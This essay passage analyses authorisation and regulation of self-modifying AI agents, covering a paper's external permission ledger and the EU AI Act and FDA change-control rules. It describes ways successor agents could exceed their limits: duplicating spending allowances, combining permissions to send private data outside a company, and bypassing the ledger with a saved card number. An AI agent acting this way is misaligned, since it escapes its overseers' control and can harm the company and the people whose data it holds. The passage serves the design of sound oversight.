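*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls this a population problem because checking each version separately can't catch it. In the paper's example, an agent that may spend 100 units has two successors. If each receives a copy of the permission, they can spend 200 between them. Successors can also combine different permissions. If one can read private data and the other can send messages outside the company, together they can send private data out, although nobody gave either of them permission to do that.

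Their solution is a ledger outside the agents, which every protected action has to go through:

- **Replacement.** The successor gets only what its predecessor hasn't spent. The ledger shuts out the old version and activates the new one in a single operation, so the two can't both act.
- **Splitting.** If one version becomes several, they divide the remaining allowance.
- **Withdrawal.** When someone withdraws a permission, every later version that depends on it loses it too, even one that was offline at the time.
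- **Rollback.** A restored version counts as a new one and gets no spent allowance back.

If the planner has spent 6,000 euros by noon, its replacement can spend 4,000. If the replacement spends 1,000 and the company then returns to the old planner, the old planner can spend the remaining 3,000.

The prototype made the intended decision in all 32 test cases under each of two set-ups. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not how well it would work in a real business. The guarantee fails if an agent can act without going through the ledger, for example by using a saved card number. Zhu and Wang are affiliated with the company Accentrust.

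This control suits whole-design search because it doesn't depend on how much of the program changed. But it only enforces the limit. A new planner could stay within 4,000 euros and spend all of it on the wrong hotels, so someone still has to decide whether an untested design should be able to spend anything. A reworded planner could reasonably keep its permissions once it passes the tests, while a new design would have to earn them again, starting with permission to suggest bookings.

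### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The law has its own tests for when a change needs fresh approval. The European Commission considers that the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems also apply to AI agents. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment but not holiday planning. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, in which one step writes the ranking and another checks it.

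The Act mostly does not apply to a search that runs before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test a thousand candidates in a sandbox without assessing them under the Act, and must assess only the version it releases.

After release, the question is whether a change counts as a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines the term, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition in the amended text of the Act. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Those requirements include accuracy, human oversight and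 risk management.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

None of these provisions mentions how many lines changed, so applying them to searched agents requires interpretation. Telling the checking step to quote the CV line behind each objection probably isn't a substantial modification, but telling it to penalise employment gaps might be, because that could affect the ranking of people who took time off to raise children. CERRE's list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes agent scaffolding and prompts that unlock new capabilities. The list is a suggestion for official guidance, and the series it belongs to had support or input from companies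 including Apple and Microsoft.

Replacing the two steps with three rankers and a vote looks much more like a substantial modification. Recital 128 of the Act gives a change of "software architecture" as an example of one that may affect compliance. Recitals help interpret a law but don't create obligations by themselves, so a provider could still argue that its new design meets every requirement as well as before. It would need test results to support that.

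A provider might try to avoid the question by specifying in advance which prompts may change, the permitted range of wording, and the tests each version must pass. That seems close to what Article 43(4) describes, if a search during use counts as continued learning. A plan that allows any program scoring above 80% seems much more doubtful, because it sets the test in advance but not the change. No text cited here settles either point.

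CERRE also cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. A provider that edits one prompt could probably reuse much of its old evidence, even if the edit is substantial. After a complete redesign, it would have little to reuse. This is a legal version of the oversight argument's second premise.

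The approver may also lack independence, because Article 43(2) lets the provider of a recruitment system carry out the assessment itself, without an outside body. If a customer buys the ranking agent and substantially modifies it by running its own search, the customer becomes the new provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Not all of these duties are in force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It doesn't postpone Article 43 itself, but a conformity assessment checks those requirements, so Article 43 probably has little practical effect until they apply.

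Systems already in use on those dates get a further exemption. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to them only if their designs change significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How "significant changes" in design relate to "substantial modification" is open to interpretation. The exemption would probably survive a reworded prompt but not a new structure. A company that wants to keep it therefore has a reason to prefer local edits, whether or not they work better.

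### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for approving planned changes in advance, but only for medical devices. A company normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, removes that requirement if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised.

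The FDA's 2024 guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices recommends three parts:

1. **A description of the modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it expects to make.
2. **A modification protocol.** It explains how it will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve.
3. **An impact assessment.** It sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and the effect of making several together.

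The third part deals with a problem that edit-by-edit acceptance misses, since the company has to consider combined effects before making the first change.

Suppose an agent reads X-ray reports and flags possible fractures for a doctor. A plan could allow new wording for the prompt in the agent's checking step, as long as each version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of cases and doesn't raise more false alarms than the original. A search could then try thousands of wordings, and the company could release the best one without a new submission. If the plan let a meta agent write any new program, its first part would be hard to write, because nobody could list the modifications in advance.

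The table shows how the two laws would probably treat each change. All entries are interpretations, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| | Reworded checking prompt | New design written by a search |
|---|---|---|
| EU, change not planned | No new assessment, unless it affects compliance or changes the purpose | New assessment likely |
| EU, change planned in advance | No new assessment if the change stays within the documented limits | Doubtful, unless the provider described this design |
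| US, no authorised plan | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New submission likely |
| US, authorised plan | No new submission if the wording follows the protocol | Doubtful, unless the plan lists this design |

A company can still use whole-design search under both sets of rules if it finishes the search first and submits the winner as a fixed design. It is much harder to comply with either set while replacing a live system with designs that nobody described in advance.
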